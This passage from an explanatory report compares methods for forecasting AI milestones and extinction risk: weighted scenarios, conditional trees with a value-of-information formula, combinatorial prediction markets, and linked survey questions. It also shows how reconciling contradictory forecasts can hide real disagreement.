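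| Slow | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Moderate | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Rapid | 20% | 80% | 16% |

The total is 27.5%. The calculation averages the estimates instead of multiplying them, so adding scenarios doesn't lower the answer the way adding steps to a chain does. If every chance of superintelligence is five points too low, the total is five points too low, however many scenarios there are. Scenarios also handle a shared cause well, since each can describe a world where everything goes fast or everything goes slowly. Their weak point is the probabilities in the second column, which may add up to far more than 100% if people judge each scenario separately, as the analysts' probabilities for the four tribes did.

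### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would change a forecast, with the size of each change. It is one of the few methods that researchers have tried on AI. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested it at the Forecasting Research Institute between 2022 and 2023. The final question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

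Interviewers spoke with 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. After giving a probability for the final question, each person named events that would substantially change that probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given an earlier event in the tree. Most interviews followed one path of increasingly strong warning signs, originally set at 2030, 2050 and 2070. The interviewers soon let people choose their own years, because these dates were too late for those who expected fast progress. A team then turned the events into 75 questions with precise conditions.

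Eight superforecasters (one of them without the official title) judged how likely each event was, and what they would think about extinction if it happened and if it didn't. McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, the amount by which its answer should reduce uncertainty about the final question. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, give a formula for this:

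VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here p is the current probability of the final event, q is the probability of the warning sign, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the final event with and without the sign. H measures uncertainty. It is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Suppose someone gives the final event a 10% chance. A sign with a 20% chance of appearing would raise this forecast to 30% if it appeared and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Learning whether the sign appears would remove 13.6% of the uncertainty on average. A more alarming sign would raise the forecast to 90% but has only a 1% chance of appearing, so learning whether it appears would remove only 5.5% on average.

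The best questions from the interviews scored much higher than the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms:

| Question | Source | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems freeze many people's assets or block them from voting, among other restrictions | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Deep learning revenue | Interviews | 1.68% |
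| Success of an effort to align superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A long-standing bet on the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts put more weight on AI's abilities and whether developers had aligned it.

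The evidence is thin, however. Eight people made the ratings, spending no more than a minute on each question. The platforms' questions were popular ones that nobody had chosen as warning signs for extinction, so they were an easy comparison. The scores also depend on how people expect to change their minds, and nobody can check those expectations until the questions start to resolve.

McCaslin and colleagues designed the method to find informative questions rather than to reduce contradictions, but the answers are easy to check for consistency because any three of p, q, p₁ and p₀ determine the fourth. In the example above, 20% × 30% + 80% × 5% = 10%, so the person is consistent. If they had said 8% instead of 5% for a world without the warning sign, their overall probability would have to be 12.4%.

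McCaslin and colleagues see the cost of the interviews as the main drawback and suggest using language models for some of the work. Dai and colleagues tested whether models can find informative questions, using 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each of eight models proposed one related question that should be settled within a given 30-day period, and was scored on how far the market price moved around the time the answer became known. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. Scores had a 0.90 correlation with general ability, so newer models probably do better.

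Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the study's warning signs and the risk of extinction given each one. The platform also offers conditional questions whose answer is a date, so it could host questions on when superintelligence will arrive if general AI does or does not arrive by 2030.

### Markets that price combinations

In a normal prediction market, each event has its own price, and linked prices may disagree until a trader finds it worthwhile to correct them. The economist Robin Hanson designed a market that keeps linked prices consistent. Traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. It keeps a probability for every possible combination of events and calculates all other prices from those probabilities.

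Suppose B requires A. The market maker gives "neither" 40%, "A without B" 30% and "A and B" 30%. The prices are therefore 60% for A, 30% for B and 50% for B given A. A trader who thinks B given A should be 75% changes that figure. In Hanson's best-known version, the trader's gain or loss is a constant times the logarithm of the new price over the old one. With a constant of 100 points, the results are:

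| Outcome | Old price | New price | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A without B | 0.30 | 0.15 | −69 points |
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.45 | +41 points |

The price of A is still 60%, the price of B has risen to 45%, and the trader neither gains nor loses if A fails. No Dutch book is possible, because every price comes from the same three numbers. A trader who thinks A is too cheap can raise its price to 80%, which also raises the price of B. The market operator has to cover any losses, which can't exceed about 120 points in this example.

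The number of combinations limits how many events a combination market can cover. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a billion combinations, but thirty milestones that each require the one before have only 31, because the only uncertainty is how many will be reached. DAGGRE and its successor SciCast, two forecasting platforms from George Mason University, made larger sets of events manageable with Bayesian networks, which map the direct links between events. SciCast covered science and technology, but both platforms closed years before Metaculus opened its question on weakly general AI in 2020, so they don't show how well a combination market would handle that chain.

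### Asking one person linked questions

The simplest improvement for most surveys and platforms is to ask the same person about linked events side by side. This sharply reduced the conjunction fallacy among statistically trained students in the Linda problem, and it removed nearly all of the incoherence in one AI model's stock forecasts. Surveys already do this when they ask about several years for a single milestone. For example, one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels asked when AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A superforecaster gave 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. A respondent who sees the three years together is unlikely to give a later year a lower probability.

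For two milestones, a survey can ask for the date of the earlier one and for the later one's chances in each case:

| General AI arrives | Probability | Superintelligence by 2035 if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| After 2035 or never | 30% | 0% | 0% |

These answers imply a 36% chance of superintelligence by 2035. If the same person also gave a direct estimate of 45%, researchers can show them both figures and ask which answer they want to change. The format also shows how the gap depends on when general AI arrives, which was the information missing from the Metaculus chain.

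Respondents may find ratios easier to judge than direct probabilities. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites earlier evidence that it helps to derive probabilities from relative judgments, such as how many times likelier one event is than another. For milestones, asking for a ratio is almost the same as asking a conditional question. If B requires A and is half as likely, the probability of B given A is 50%.

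Conditional questions are also useful to governments. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios, because a probability alone gives little information about what a policy would achieve. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that readers fill in their own probabilities for another forecaster's steps. Two people who disagree about the final event can then find which step they disagree about.

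No published study seems to have shown forecasters their own contradictions about AI milestones and measured whether their revised answers were better. Indirect evidence comes from AI models, whose accuracy improved about three times as much when they read the reasons behind conflicting forecasts as when they only adjusted the numbers. A person asked to choose which answer to change also has to think about reasons. A survey could ask the linked questions far apart, then show each person their answers together. Asking them apart first records the person's inconsistency, which may be a sign of what they know.

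None of this helps if the later milestone can be met without the earlier one. The surest way to prevent that is to include the earlier milestone's conditions in the later one's definition, as the AI Futures Project did when it required a superhuman AI researcher to qualify as an automated coder. On Metaculus, adding the Atari game from the weakly general AI question to the conditions for general AI would remove one of the ways the second milestone could be met without the first.

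The conditions for settling a question also affect forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 came mostly from these conditions. The question counts a Millennium Prize Problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication.

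Under this rule, a solution published in September 2026 couldn't count before September 2028, even if mathematicians accepted it at once. A chain that used this question as an early milestone would make the gap to the next milestone look at least two years shorter than it is.

### What agreement can hide

Adjusting contradictory forecasts to make them consistent also removes evidence of the contradiction. In 2023 the AI researchers' forecasts put high-level machine intelligence in 2047 and full automation of labor in 2116. If the first entails the second, an analyst could resolve the conflict by moving both to about 2081, a date that neither group of respondents gave. Readers would then no longer see that two similar questions had produced answers 69 years apart, a gap that is one of the best available measures of how unsettled the researchers' views are. Publishing the original answers next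 to the adjusted ones keeps that gap visible.

People who fix their own contradictions can hide uncertainty in a similar way. Someone who first says 60% for general AI may change every later answer to fit it, even if those answers were better supported. If the 60% is wrong, the changed answers will be wrong too, and they will no longer conflict with it. Asking different people the questions in different orders would reveal this, since the changed answers would depend on which question came first.

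Combination markets spread errors fastest. If B requires A and a false rumor moves the price of A from 60% to 80%, the price of B given A stays at 50%, so B rises from 30% to 40% even though nobody has traded on B. But once the rumor is disproved, a single trade on A corrects both prices. On a platform with separate questions, forecasters would have to notice and correct each error separately.
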